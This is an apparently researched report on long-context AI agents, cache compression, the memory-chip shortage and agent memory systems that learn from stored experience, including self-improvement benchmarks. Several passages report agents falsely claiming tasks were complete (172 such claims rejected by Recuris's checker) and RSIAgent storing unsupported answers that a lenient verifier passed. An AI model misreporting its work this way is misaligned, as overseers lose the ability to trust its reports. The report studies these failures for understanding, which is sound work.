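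All three models do worse on CorpusQA. Length may not be the cause, since the questions might be hard in a short text too, and DeepSeek reports no scores for shorter versions. But the agent in the example needs something like both skills. If it already suspects the training text, it only has to find other jumps at step 3,000. Otherwise, it has to notice that two unrelated experiments went wrong at the same point, which is more like combining documents.

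### What compaction loses

When an agent's record outgrows its context window, the harness has to remove something. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and each experiment adds 20,000. Whenever the context reaches 800,000 tokens, the harness replaces it with a summary of 20,000. The first compaction comes after experiment 40 and leaves an average of 500 tokens for each experiment. Others follow after experiments 79, 118 and 157. At experiment 180, the summary covers the first 157 experiments, with an average of about 130 tokens for each.

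A note that the loss jumped at step 3,000 takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so there is room for it, but the model has to keep it at every compaction. If the note had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have a 66% chance of surviving all four. If it had a 50% chance each time, it would have a 6% chance of surviving all four.

In practice the chances are not independent, because a note that seemed important in the first summary will probably seem important in the second. But once a summary leaves out the step, the loss is permanent, because every later summary starts from a text that does not contain it.

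The harness could prevent this loss of detail with a rule requiring the agent to record the step of every jump in the loss, which would take only a few thousand tokens for all 200 experiments. Recuris, an agent system covered in the next section, keeps structured task state for similar reasons. But a rule protects only the kinds of detail its author expected to matter. For large tool outputs, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping the originals in files outside the window. Compaction then destroys none of them, although the search problem remains.

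A cruder method is to delete part of the history without summarising it. DeepSeek's V3.2 model discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this forced the model to rebuild its understanding of the problem from scratch. V4 has a larger window, so it can keep all its reasoning in tasks that use tools, though it still discards earlier reasoning in ordinary conversation. An agent doing research needs that reasoning, because the logs record what happened in an experiment but not why the agent tried it.

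Compressing the cache loses information differently from compacting the text. Compacting selects what to keep once and discards the rest, whereas an indexer selects from the whole context again for every token. A line that was irrelevant up to experiment 179 can still rank among the top 512 entries in experiment 180. At 890 bytes per token, the record from experiment 12 onwards would take only 3 GB. The harness would then no longer have to compact for lack of chip memory, but V4.1-Flash still accepts only a million tokens.

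### Is longer context an engineering problem?

Amodei told Patel that extending the context is an engineering problem that needs no further research. Companies have to train models on longer texts and then serve those models to users, which means storing the whole KV cache and moving it around the chips' memory. He suggested that models do worse in long contexts because companies train them at one length and serve them at a longer one. He also said he no longer follows the technical details.

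Patel questioned why Amodei expected windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens, which Patel associated with six months of learning on the job. He said windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, but had then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. Users also reported that models became worse at taking the whole context into account. He added that training on longer texts should mean fewer examples for the same amount of computation.

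Advertised windows have grown more than Patel suggested, but he was right that growth slowed. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro three months later, and 2 million for Grok 4.20 in February 2026. The largest window in its list grew about sixtyfold between 2020 and late 2023 and eightfold in the next three months, but only doubled in the following two years. During those two years, more companies began offering a million tokens. Anthropic's largest window, for example, went from 200,000 tokens with Claude 3 Opus to a million with Claude Opus 4.6.

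DeepSeek's work supports Amodei on storage. At 890 bytes per token, 10 million tokens would take 8.9 GB and 100 million would take 89 GB, compared with 33 TB for 100 million in a standard cache. Inventing new forms of attention is arguably research, but DeepSeek has already completed it, and memory is no longer a good reason to think that such windows are impossible.

Amodei's explanation for the loss of quality, a mismatch between training and use, is less convincing. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's retrieval is stable only up to 128,000 tokens and visibly declines after that. The mismatch therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

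A weaker version of his explanation could still be right, because these models train less on long texts than their maximum length suggests. V4.1-Flash trained on 64,000-token sequences for most of its pretraining, and on million-token sequences only for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also packs several documents into one sequence and blocks attention between them, so the model learns nothing about using information from far back when a million-token sequence is made up of short documents. More training on long documents might therefore reduce the decline.

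Patel's point about examples is arithmetically correct. V4.1-Flash processes about 100 million tokens per weight update, which is roughly 1,500 sequences of 64,000 tokens but only about 100 of a million. This matters little in pretraining, because a long sequence can contain many short documents. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where one attempt at a long task can use much of the window and may produce only one score. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that raising the limit to a million tokens during reinforcement learning continued to improve results on very long tasks.

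Amodei's claim therefore looks right for storage and plausible for finding a passage among a million tokens. It is much less certain for combining information across 10 million tokens or more, because these tests stop at a million tokens, where the best model misses more than a quarter of CorpusQA questions. Using six months of experience would probably depend most on combining information in this way.

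### One long context or many agents

A laboratory that runs many agents has to divide its chip memory among them. If each of N agents has a context of L tokens, and each token takes b bytes of cache, the caches need N × L × b bytes in total. Suppose a server has 1,000 GB free after loading the model's weights. The table gives the largest number of agents whose caches would fit.

| Context per agent | Cache like Llama 3.1 70B | Cache like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
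|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 23 | 8,778 |
| 1 million tokens | 3 | 1,123 |
| 4 million tokens, the whole month in the example | 0 | 280 |

The last row exceeds the context windows of both models. The processors would also probably become too slow long before they served thousands of agents. With a standard cache, however, the laboratory has to choose between three agents with a long record each and 23 with a short one. The 23 will try more ideas but may repeat one another's mistakes.

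Reading the memory also takes time. With standard attention, the chips must read an agent's whole cache to write each token. If the server's chips together read 50 TB per second, reading 1,000 GB of caches takes 20 milliseconds, so no agent can write more than 50 tokens per second. Sparse attention reads only the search keys and the selected entries, about 0.2 GB for a million-token context in V4.1-Flash.

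An agent does not need its cache in chip memory while it waits, and the agent in the example spends most of its time waiting for training runs of about three and a half hours. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a system that keeps caches on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so that an agent can resume without reprocessing its whole context. This reduces the need for chip memory but requires more of the cheaper storage and more data transfer between machines. DeepSeek names storage and the connections between machines, along with chip memory, as limits on how widely people can use agents for long tasks.

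Agents can also divide a job so that none of them needs the full record. DeepSeek tested teams in which a lead agent creates others, each starting with either no history or a copy of the lead's. After eight hours on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, 30.0% of the teams' attempts met the standard for success, compared with 20.4% for single agents. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary, and the teams and single agents had the same time but not the same amount of computation.

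Dividing the work among agents can also hide connections like the one in the example. If one agent runs experiment 12 and another runs experiment 180, neither has both jumps at step 3,000 in its context unless it reads the other's logs.

### The supply of memory chips

AI processors keep their weights and active caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. Demand for HBM exceeds supply. Chey Tae-won chairs SK Group, which controls SK Hynix, the maker of about 57% of the world's HBM. In March 2026, he said that the industry's supply of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, was more than 20% below demand and would take four to five years to catch up (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*).

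SK Hynix has since repeated the forecast. In August its chief executive said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030 and described HBM as severely short worldwide, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company again predicted a shortage through 2030 in October, and that its quarterly revenue reached a record $78.3 billion.

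SK hynix has a motive to predict scarcity because it profits from high prices, but its customers seem to expect scarcity too. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

The shortage also affects the cheaper storage that can hold idle caches. Manufacturers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the combined price of ordinary memory and solid-state drives would rise 130% by the end of 2026. Samsung and Micron are building new plants, but neither expects output from them before about 2028.

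These forecasts cover chips, but the effect of chip supply on AI agents also depends on how well software uses the chips. If a laboratory could buy only 80% of the HBM it wanted, it could hold a fifth less context at any one time. The change from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash cut the memory needed per token by about three-quarters within a year. For caches, then, better software can far more than offset a shortage of that size.

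The weights also need HBM, and smaller caches don't shrink them. At 4 bits each, V4.1-Flash's 552 billion main weights would take 276 GB, as much as the caches of 310 agents with a million tokens each. Training needs more memory, because the chips must also hold intermediate results and the planned changes to the weights. The memory shortage would therefore affect a laboratory that relies on frequent retraining more than one that relies on long contexts.

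Suppose the shortage did reduce the number of agents by a fifth, and research progress were proportional to that number. The slowdown factor k would then be 1.25, and a year's progress would take fifteen months.

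## How can a model with fixed weights learn from stored experience?

Notes on disk take up no chip memory until a model reads them, so an agent can keep far more of its experience in files than in its context. It learns from these files through a repeated cycle: the agent acts, the harness records what happened, a model condenses the record into a short lesson, and software retrieves the lesson when it seems relevant to a later task. If the lesson proves wrong or goes out of date, the agent revises it.

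The model chooses each action a from the task x, the history h of the current attempt and the retrieved notes m:

a ~ π(x, h, m; θ).

The weights θ stay the same, so everything the agent learns from earlier tasks has to reach it through m.

In the month of 200 experiments, the agent would ideally summarise the log of experiment 12 as "loss jumped at step 3,000 with clipping off, cause unknown", retrieve that note during experiment 180, and then revise its notes on every optimiser it had rejected because of the same jump. Each of these steps can fail, and four agent systems from 2026 show how.

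### Losing track of the task

An agent can have all the information it needs and still not finish a task. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from τ²-Retail, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop customers. A customer wants to return two skateboards and a smart watch, and to exchange an e-reader for one with 32 GB. An ordinary agent gets the customer's final agreement but never enters the return or the exchange in the shop's system.

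In tasks that required a change to the shop's database, the ordinary agent made no change in 42% of its attempts. It had usually looked up the right information, since every version Yu and colleagues tested made 88% to 98% of the necessary queries, even on long tasks.

The Recuris system (August 2026) keeps a working state, a short list of goals separate from the conversation. Each entry has a description, a status (pending, done or blocked), the evidence for that status and a note of any obstacle. After each action, the harness proposes an update to the list. A checker compares the update with the shop software's output and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. In the example, the return stays pending until a receipt arrives, and the exchange is still on the list after that. With Recuris, the share of attempts that made none of the required changes fell from 42% to 16%.

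The working state lasts for only one task. Recuris also has a skill store, a set of short written procedures that it carries from task to task. Yu and colleagues write the whole memory as

M = (E, W, ρ, C),

where E is the skill store, W sets out what the working state tracks, ρ is the rule for retrieving skills and C is the set of checkers. All four can change as the system learns.

### Storing a false lesson

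RSIAgent (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) practises with unfamiliar software before it attempts a task. One agent sets exercises, a second carries them out, and a third verifies the results without seeing the second agent's reasoning or memory. The second agent then decides what to write down.

In one exercise, an agent had to watch a railway booking page for free seats. It misread some seats because columns containing the word "FREE" were about 72 pixels wide and the others about 36, so the seats moved across the screen as availability changed. The agent recorded this explanation along with its readings. The saved screenshots contain the same information, but a later agent using only the screenshots would have to work out the explanation again.

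A lesson like this is only as reliable as the verdict behind it. In some form-filling tasks, RSIAgent treated a marker for missing data as a valid answer, or treated missing information as a "no". The verifier sometimes passed forms with unsupported answers, so the agent saved these habits as rules and followed them in later attempts without asking for the missing facts. More practice did not help, because the exercises never tested what to do when information was unavailable.

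A false lesson can also keep the agent from correcting it. If the agent shortens its summary of experiment 12 to "clipping doesn't matter", it has a false rule and less reason to run the experiment that would disprove it. To prevent this, RSIAgent's instructions tell the agent to keep any uncertainty in its notes and to narrow claims that go beyond the evidence.

### Retrieving the wrong note

The software usually retrieves notes by similarity. A small model converts each note and the current task into a list of numbers, and the software picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the task's. But a note about a similar task may be useless or even misleading.

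Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, add a measure of how useful each memory has been. Their system stores the original task, a summary of the attempt and a usefulness score Q. It first finds a few sufficiently similar memories, then ranks them by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q,

after putting both quantities on a common scale. The highest-ranked memories go into the context. When the attempt ends with a reward r, the system updates every memory it used:

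Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Suppose success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and α is 0.2. If a memory's value starts at 0 and the memory is used in three successful attempts in a row, its value rises to 0.20, 0.36 and then 0.49. A failure then lowers it to 0.39. MemRL therefore does reinforcement learning on its stored memories without changing the model's weights.

The method worked best with λ, which sets the balance between similarity and Q, at 0.5. Performance levelled off when the method used similarity alone and became erratic when it gave Q too much weight. On a set of computer science questions, retrieving three memories worked better than retrieving one or five.

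Zhang and colleagues ran MemRL ten times through five sets of tasks, including programming, database work and exam questions. On the last pass, it solved an average of 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.6% for the best rival memory system and 63.1% for models without memory. Much of this gain may come from repetition. Over ten independent attempts without memory, the models solved 74.3% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.8% with MemRL, a difference of 5.5 points.

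The usefulness scores predict success well, with the success rate rising from 21.5% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group to 88.1% in the highest. But this does not show that the memories caused the success, since a memory that the system retrieves mainly for easy tasks will get a high score even if it doesn't help. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that when the system retrieves several memories together, it cannot determine which of them was responsible for the result.

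MemRL would probably not help in experiment 180. The note on gradient clipping might fail the similarity test, and a note that the system has never retrieved can't have earned a high score. The method is better suited to an agent that does many similar tasks, and its mathematical guarantees assume that the mix of tasks doesn't change. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have little in common, lessons from other questions gave no advantage over feedback on the same question.

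Recuris relies more on timing than on similarity when it supplies skills. When the agent drafts an action that would change the shop's database, the harness holds the action back and gives the agent the skill for that kind of action. The agent then redrafts the action with the skill in its context.

The timing made a large difference. Yu and colleagues compared this rule with a version that put the same ten skills in the context at every turn and let the model decide when to use them. Recuris solved 83.6% of tasks, while the version with constant access solved 65.6% and used 46% more tokens per solved task. With the working state but no skills, the agent solved 82.0%, so constant access to the skills was considerably worse than having none.

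A retrieval rule can also fail completely. One updated version of Recuris's memory contained skills that the agent never received in 86 test tasks, and it did not score clearly better than the starting memory. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the skills were useless.

### Revising the memory

Old advice stays in memory even after the agent writes something better, so RSIAgent instructs the agent to review the whole memory after each exercise and correct older notes that the new evidence contradicts. In one case this reduced the memory from 13,243 bytes to 11,510. Several agents can practise at the same time, but they update the memory one after another, each starting from the latest version, so that one agent does not overwrite what another has just learned.

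Over eight accepted updates, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and removed none, which left 17 pairs of near-duplicates. Yu and colleagues removed several skills from one version without a measurable loss, so the extra skills seem to have done little harm in a collection this size. Keeping old skills could do more harm in AI research, where a new version of the training code can make previously correct advice wrong.

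The harder problem is finding which part of the memory needs revising. Recuris records the working state, the retrieved skills, the action, the result and the checkers' decisions at every step. After a failure, a separate Meta-Agent, which runs on Claude Code, reads this trace and attributes the failure to one of the four parts of M. It attributes a missing or incorrect procedure to the skill store, a forgotten goal to the working state, a skill retrieved late or not at all to the retrieval rule, and a goal wrongly marked as done to a checker. The Meta-Agent then edits only the parts it has identified.

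To test this, Yu and colleagues deliberately broke one part of a working memory and asked a model to say which. The model was right 13.0% of the time when told only that the task had failed, 37.0% with an ordinary transcript of the attempt, and 64.8% with the full trace. The gap between the first and last figures somewhat overstates the trace's benefit, because always naming the same part would have scored 33.3%.

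The trace helped most with retrieval failures. The model identified 38.9% of them from the trace and none from the transcript. A transcript records what the agent read and did, but it doesn't show that a note is missing. Similarly, if the agent in experiment 180 runs a search that misses experiment 12, nothing in the results will show the omission. However, the test covered only 27 planted faults, which the model judged twice each, and natural failures may be harder to diagnose.

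Before Recuris adopts a change to its memory, the harness runs the old and new versions of the memory on the tasks that failed and on a separate set of development tasks, some of which the old version already solves. The harness accepts the new version only if that version fixes the failure without making the other results worse by more than a preset amount.

For τ²-Retail, Yu and colleagues used 16 tasks for learning, 12 for testing changes, and 86 for the final evaluation. Twelve tasks are too few to measure most improvements. In one round, a new version of the memory scored 6.2 points higher on those 12 tasks, but the test rejected it because the 95% confidence interval ran from −8.3 to +22.9. On the 86 final tasks, that version scored 11.9 points above the starting memory.

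In another run, Yu and colleagues recorded the results of the development test but did not enforce them. The test would have rejected two of the three new versions, yet all three scored 14.5 to 18.0 points above the starting memory on the final tasks. Over a few rounds, the test seems to reject more good changes than bad ones. Rejecting good changes raises the slowdown factor k, because the same progress takes more rounds. A larger test set would reduce these mistakes, but each round would take longer.

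### How much of Recuris's gain comes from memory?

Recuris improved results in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark. On τ²-Retail, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 58.3% to 76.1%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 72.4% to 87.9%. Neither model helped build the memory, which came from the failures of a mid-sized model, Doubao 2.0 Pro. Doubao's own score rose from 58.1% to 81.4%.

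Many of the other gains were small. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only 12 of the 37 combinations. The retail scores also cover all 114 tasks, including the 28 that Yu and colleagues had used to build or test the memory. With Doubao, nearly all the updated versions still scored 9 to 17 points above the starting memory on the remaining 86 tasks.

The paper reports a 32.2-point advantage for Recuris on the longest tasks. Across four groups of retail tasks, divided by length, the advantage ranges from 17.0 to 44.7 points and does not steadily decline as tasks get longer. These results are good evidence that Recuris still helps on long tasks, but weaker evidence that it helps more as tasks get longer.

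To find the source of the gain, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system and ran Doubao on the retail tasks again.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 58.1% |
| Skills, no working state | 60.1% |
| Working state, no skills | 82.0% |
| Both (Recuris) | 83.6% |

In this test, the working state alone, which records what remains to be done in the current task, accounts for 23.9 of the 25.4 points gained. Adding the skills, which are procedures learned in earlier tasks, contributes about 1.5 points, which could be chance. On τ²-Airline, a similar benchmark with airline customers, the skills appeared to add 4.5 points to the working state, but with only 50 tasks, none of the differences were clear.

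Hiding the list of goals from the agent lowered its score by 17.3 points on the shop tasks but had no measurable effect on the airline tasks. The airline tasks benefited instead from a review of each action before the agent carried it out, which added 13.5 points. A further check rejected 172 false claims of completion but did not improve results on either set of tasks, probably because it ran after the database had already changed.

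The working state is part of the harness, but its design is partly learned. In two runs, the Meta-Agent added a field to track whether the customer had authorised a request. To separate the effect of learning from that of the surrounding software, Yu and colleagues also tested four models with a starting memory that held nothing learned. The results changed by −0.6 to +5.2 points, all within the range of chance, so they conclude that the gain comes from learning.

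That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because three of the four models gained almost nothing from the full system either. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, gained 15.4 points, 5.2 with the starting memory and another 10.2 after learning. Learning may therefore explain about two-thirds of its gain, though the margin of error is wide. The model mostly learned discipline, such as what to verify and how to recognize when a job is unfinished.

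Recuris helped much less on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that share no tools or policies. Thirteen attempts to learn across tasks produced no accepted change. Yu and colleagues then let the system write lessons after a failure and use them when it retried the same task. The ordinary agent solved 30 of the 87 tasks in one attempt. With four attempts, it solved 51 with an unchanged memory and 53 with new lessons between attempts, so nearly all the improvement came from retrying.

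AI research shares features with both kinds of benchmark. Successive experiments use the same code, data and tools, as the shop tasks do, but each may test a new idea. Retries also take longer, since one failed experiment in the running example takes three and a half hours. A lesson that avoids even one attempt could therefore be more useful there than on a benchmark where attempts are quick.

### When lessons matter more

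Skills contributed little in the shop because the agent usually knew what to do but didn't do it. Stored lessons should help more when the agent lacks local knowledge. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests such a case with a simulated law firm. The firm's 9,288 files contain about 108 million tokens, over a hundred times what a million-token context window can hold.

The Recursa system first reads the files and writes a guide to them. It then works through 150 training tasks. Several learners each take a group of tasks, diagnose the failures, edit the skills and instructions, and rerun the failed tasks. They also rerun some tasks that had succeeded, to check that the edits haven't broken anything. Another learner merges their work. The same model does the legal tasks and writes the lessons, but a different model, Qwen3.8-Max, grades the answers.

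On 100 tasks that Recursa had not trained on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 55%, and Qwen3.8-Flash's rose from 35% to 46%. Both models already used Recursa's harness when they got the lower scores, so the gains come from what the system wrote down. Most of the improvement came from working on tasks. The guide to the files barely changed the number of correct answers, although it reduced the tokens DeepSeek's model had to read by roughly a fifth to a quarter.

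For example, one question asks for the latest signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" covenant, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before training, Qwen3.8-Flash accepted only clauses with "No-Shop" in the heading. After training, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it prohibited, and found a more recent agreement. This way of searching is much closer to what the agent needs in experiment 180, where the relevant note may describe the problem in different words.

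The 55% figure is probably a little high because it is the best result on the test tasks from Recursa's five rounds with DeepSeek's model. Choosing the round with the best training score would have given 48%, still 18 points above the starting score.

RSIAgent's gains are harder to interpret. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of desktop software, practice raised its average score from 72.0% to 79.0% and the number of tasks it fully completed from 31 to 35 out of 82. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, its average rose from 83.8% to 84.8%, and it fully completed one more of the 67 tasks. Both averages are above the published results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, but the systems used different harnesses. Astra also fully completed one more task than RSIAgent on Agents' Last Exam.

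The exercises were also designed around the test task, and the final stage of practice included attempts at it, so the experiment is closer to a rehearsal than to general learning. Only 41 of the OSWorld tasks and 19 of the others have new scores after practice, and the rest keep their old ones. For at least part of OSWorld, Zhu, Fan and colleagues chose tasks whose first scores left room for improvement. Some of those scores would probably have risen on a second attempt without practice.

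### What people keep fixed

The four systems differ in how much of themselves they can change and in where they get their feedback.

| System | What changes between rounds | What people keep fixed | Who or what judges an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL | Stored experiences and their usefulness scores | Weights, retrieval formula and update rule | The benchmark |
| Recuris | Skills, working-state design, retrieval rule and checkers | Weights, tools, Meta-Agent and the test for changes | The benchmark |
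| RSIAgent | Files of lessons and the next exercises | Weights, the three agents' roles and their instructions | A verifier model, without the benchmark's scores |
| Recursa | Instructions, skills and notes on past learning | Weights and harness | A model that applies the benchmark's criteria |

Learning without the benchmark's scores is closer to ordinary use, where nobody supplies the right answers, but RSIAgent can learn false lessons when its verifier makes a mistake. An AI research agent gets better feedback than RSIAgent does when an experiment produces a number, though experiment 180 shows that even an accurate number can support the wrong conclusion.

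None of the systems changes its weights, and people designed most of the procedure each one uses to improve. A better skill store helps Recuris serve customers, but it doesn't make the Meta-Agent better at writing those skills. Recursa comes closer to recursive self-improvement because its learners also keep notes on how the learning went, such as which ways of dividing the tasks led to duplicated work, and read them before the next round.

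## Do gains from stored experience accumulate?

An agent that keeps notes can get better at tasks it has practised, at new tasks, and at improving itself. Only the third is recursive, because each round of learning makes the next one more productive, but people often take a rising score on practised or new tasks as evidence of it.

In the running example, saved settings would help the agent repeat experiment 12. If it also learned from its notes to check the training text before judging any new optimiser, it would do better on experiments it had never run. It would show that it was getting better at research only if its second hundred experiments achieved more than they would have under its original way of choosing experiments. Comparing them with the first hundred would not settle this. The easiest gains usually come first, so an agent could gain less each week even while choosing better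 experiments.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a score that rises from task to task does not show that memory caused the rise. Experimenters can test whether it did by running a copy of the agent and wiping its memory before every task. They can run another copy with its whole history in the context to see whether a memory system does more than supply extra text.

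### From practised tasks to new ones

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) used six computer games to measure how far improvements carry over. It tested three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. ACE adds lessons to a written playbook, and AHE also revises the agent's prompts, tools and code. HyperAgents has a separate improver that edits the agent's code and can also edit itself. Each method learned on each game, giving 18 combinations.

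| Where the agent played after learning | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Levels it had already played | 10 of 18 |
| New levels of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder levels | 14 of 18 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main ability (HyperAgents only) | 5 of 8 |

The agents improved less often on familiar levels than on new ones, probably because Xu and colleagues measured the two over different periods. They compared an agent's first attempt at a familiar level with a replay during training, but they tested it on new levels before any learning and after all of it.

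The gains varied widely between games. In the game Combat, HyperAgents raised its score on new levels from 0.597 to 1.433, and on harder levels from 0.233 to 1.314. In Hero, its score on new levels fell from 0.100 to 0.085. Practising on varied levels also helped. When HyperAgents practised a single Combat level repeatedly, it scored only 0.772 on new ones.

After learning on the game Hero, all three methods got better at another game, Sweepmine, but learning on Sweepmine made them slightly worse at Hero. These results are good evidence that stored experience helps with new tasks of a familiar kind, but it helped with a different game only about half the time.

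### Do memory systems beat raw history?

Xu and colleagues compared each agent with itself before learning, so their results don't show whether the agent needed an elaborate method or would have done as well by rereading everything that had happened so far.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tests agents in six areas, from software engineering to poker, to see whether gains from stored experience accumulate. Each area has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only through experience. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Using fewer queries raises its score, so learning what the tables contain helps it on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

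They measured learning as

gain = (s − b) / (m − b),

where s is the system's average score with its experience, b is its average when it starts afresh on every question, and m is the maximum. A gain of 20% means that experience delivered a fifth of the possible improvement. They also scored every system against the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without memory. The table shows the results for systems that use GPT-5.4.

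| System | What it keeps | Gain | Score against the common baseline | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | The whole conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts, ten of them retrieved at each step | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Codex | The conversation, with compaction | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE | A playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Notes the model rewrites at each step | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |

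Asawa and colleagues conclude that raw history outperforms dedicated memory systems. That conclusion is too strong for Mem0, which matched raw history on gain, and the margins of error on their scores overlap widely. The evidence that raw history outperforms the notepad is better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, raw history had a gain of 25.4%, the highest of any system, and scored 22.3% against the common baseline. The notepad had a gain of 18.2% but scored only 3.5% against that baseline. The notepad version must have started from a lower level than the plain version, so much of its gain only brought it up to the plain version's starting level.

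Written skills did no better on average in another test. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent saw an evaluator's feedback and could add to or edit a library of skills. Experience raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field.

Guan and colleagues then tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three fields without the library, but with the history and feedback. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.469 with no experience, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 with all three. The library tended to help on tasks with one exact answer and hurt on open-ended ones, perhaps because the agents stuck too closely to earlier solutions. Some of what the agents learned may have been shallow. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact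 answers rose from 0.321 to 0.857 with or without the library, and feedback on the expected form of an answer could explain part of that increase.

One weakness of raw history is that it has to fit in the model's context window. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 memory methods with one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on long tool-use tasks. With a 16,000-token window, the model solved 28.5% of tasks by itself and 43.0% with the best method. With 128,000 tokens, it solved 39.5% by itself and 48.0% with the best method, but six of the 15 methods now made it worse. The gains at both lengths are somewhat overstated because the best method was picked after the results were known.

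Wang and colleagues also tested whether memories from earlier tasks help with later ones, this time using a model with no memory as the baseline. They report that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. On the hard tasks, the model scored 0.0% without memory and 13.0% with ACE. On the easy tasks, it scored 52.1% without memory and lower with every memory method.

But the tasks had been sorted into groups by the model's own score without memory. Tasks on which the model happened to do badly went into the hard group, and a second attempt at them would probably have gone better even without memory. Averaging the easy, medium and hard groups removes this effect. The model then scores 21.6% without memory and between 20.0% and 24.8% with the various methods. Seven of the methods score above 21.6% and six score below it.

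Most sequences in *Continual Learning Bench* have only tens of tasks, so raw history is a hard baseline to beat on these benchmarks. But the situation of an agent with a month of research logs is closer to the 16,000-token test.

### Does learning make the next round more productive?

An experimenter can test for recursion by comparing a system that is allowed to improve its own method of improving with one that must keep its original method. Xu and colleagues did this in Combat, starting from an ordinary agent harness made by DeepSeek.

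| Version | Score on new Combat levels |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 0.751 |
| Harness improves, improver stays fixed | 1.207 |
| Harness and improver both improve | 1.326 |

Nearly four-fifths of the total gain came without any change to the improver. The remaining 0.119 is what we would expect if the system had become better at improving itself, but with one game and one comparison, it could easily be chance. It is also small compared with the differences between models, since the same method scored 1.274 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.941 with Claude Opus 5.5.

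The system also needed explicit permission and encouragement to work on its improver. In the main experiment, HyperAgents was free to edit any of its code, but none of the changes it kept affected the improver. It still reached 1.433 in Combat, more than any version that did edit its improver, although it started from a different harness. Across all three methods, 88% of the changes kept were to prompts and notes, and the rest were to the harness.

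A game score makes this test artificial, because getting better at Combat does not help anyone write a better improver. In AI research, getting better at new tasks is harder to separate from getting better at making improvements. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects, each with a fixed budget, and measures how the experience they keep from earlier projects affects their starting point, what they explore and their final results. An agent that does better on a new project of this kind has become better at producing improvements. If it can also apply those improvements to itself, the process is recursive.

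### Why do gains level off?

Researchers often report that self-improving systems gain quickly and then stop. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this saturation the empirical consensus on current self-improvement, and notes that a model revising its own text usually stops improving within a few rounds.

The benchmarks less clearly support the idea that gains rise and then level off. Asawa and colleagues plotted the progress of their best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with raw history, in all six areas. Its score in sales forecasting rose by the third problem and then held steady. In a task about mapping radio channels, it kept improving steadily. It hardly improved at all in software, poker and the study of disease, so those results don't show gains leveling off.

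A plateau can also appear when memory works perfectly. Suppose a task has a fixed number of hidden facts, and each problem has a 30% chance of revealing each fact. An agent that never forgets will know on average 1 − 0.7ⁿ of the facts after n problems, which is 66% after three and 97% after ten. It learns quickly and then stops because there is nothing left to learn. Something like this may have happened in sales forecasting, but it cannot be the full explanation, because even the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement across the six areas.

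Another explanation is that memory fills with noise. When later information had replaced a fact, the model in *EvoMemBench* did better by itself than with any of the memory methods. On the simpler questions, it answered 65% correctly by itself and 54% with the best method. Asawa and colleagues saw agents hold on to early mistakes despite feedback that they were wrong. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, collected more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often.

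Yet raw history, noise included, worked as well as or better than most of the systems that clean it up. So at these lengths, the amount of stored material is probably a smaller problem than the errors a model makes when it turns experience into lessons. It may drop a detail or write too broad a rule, as in the false lesson about gradient clipping.

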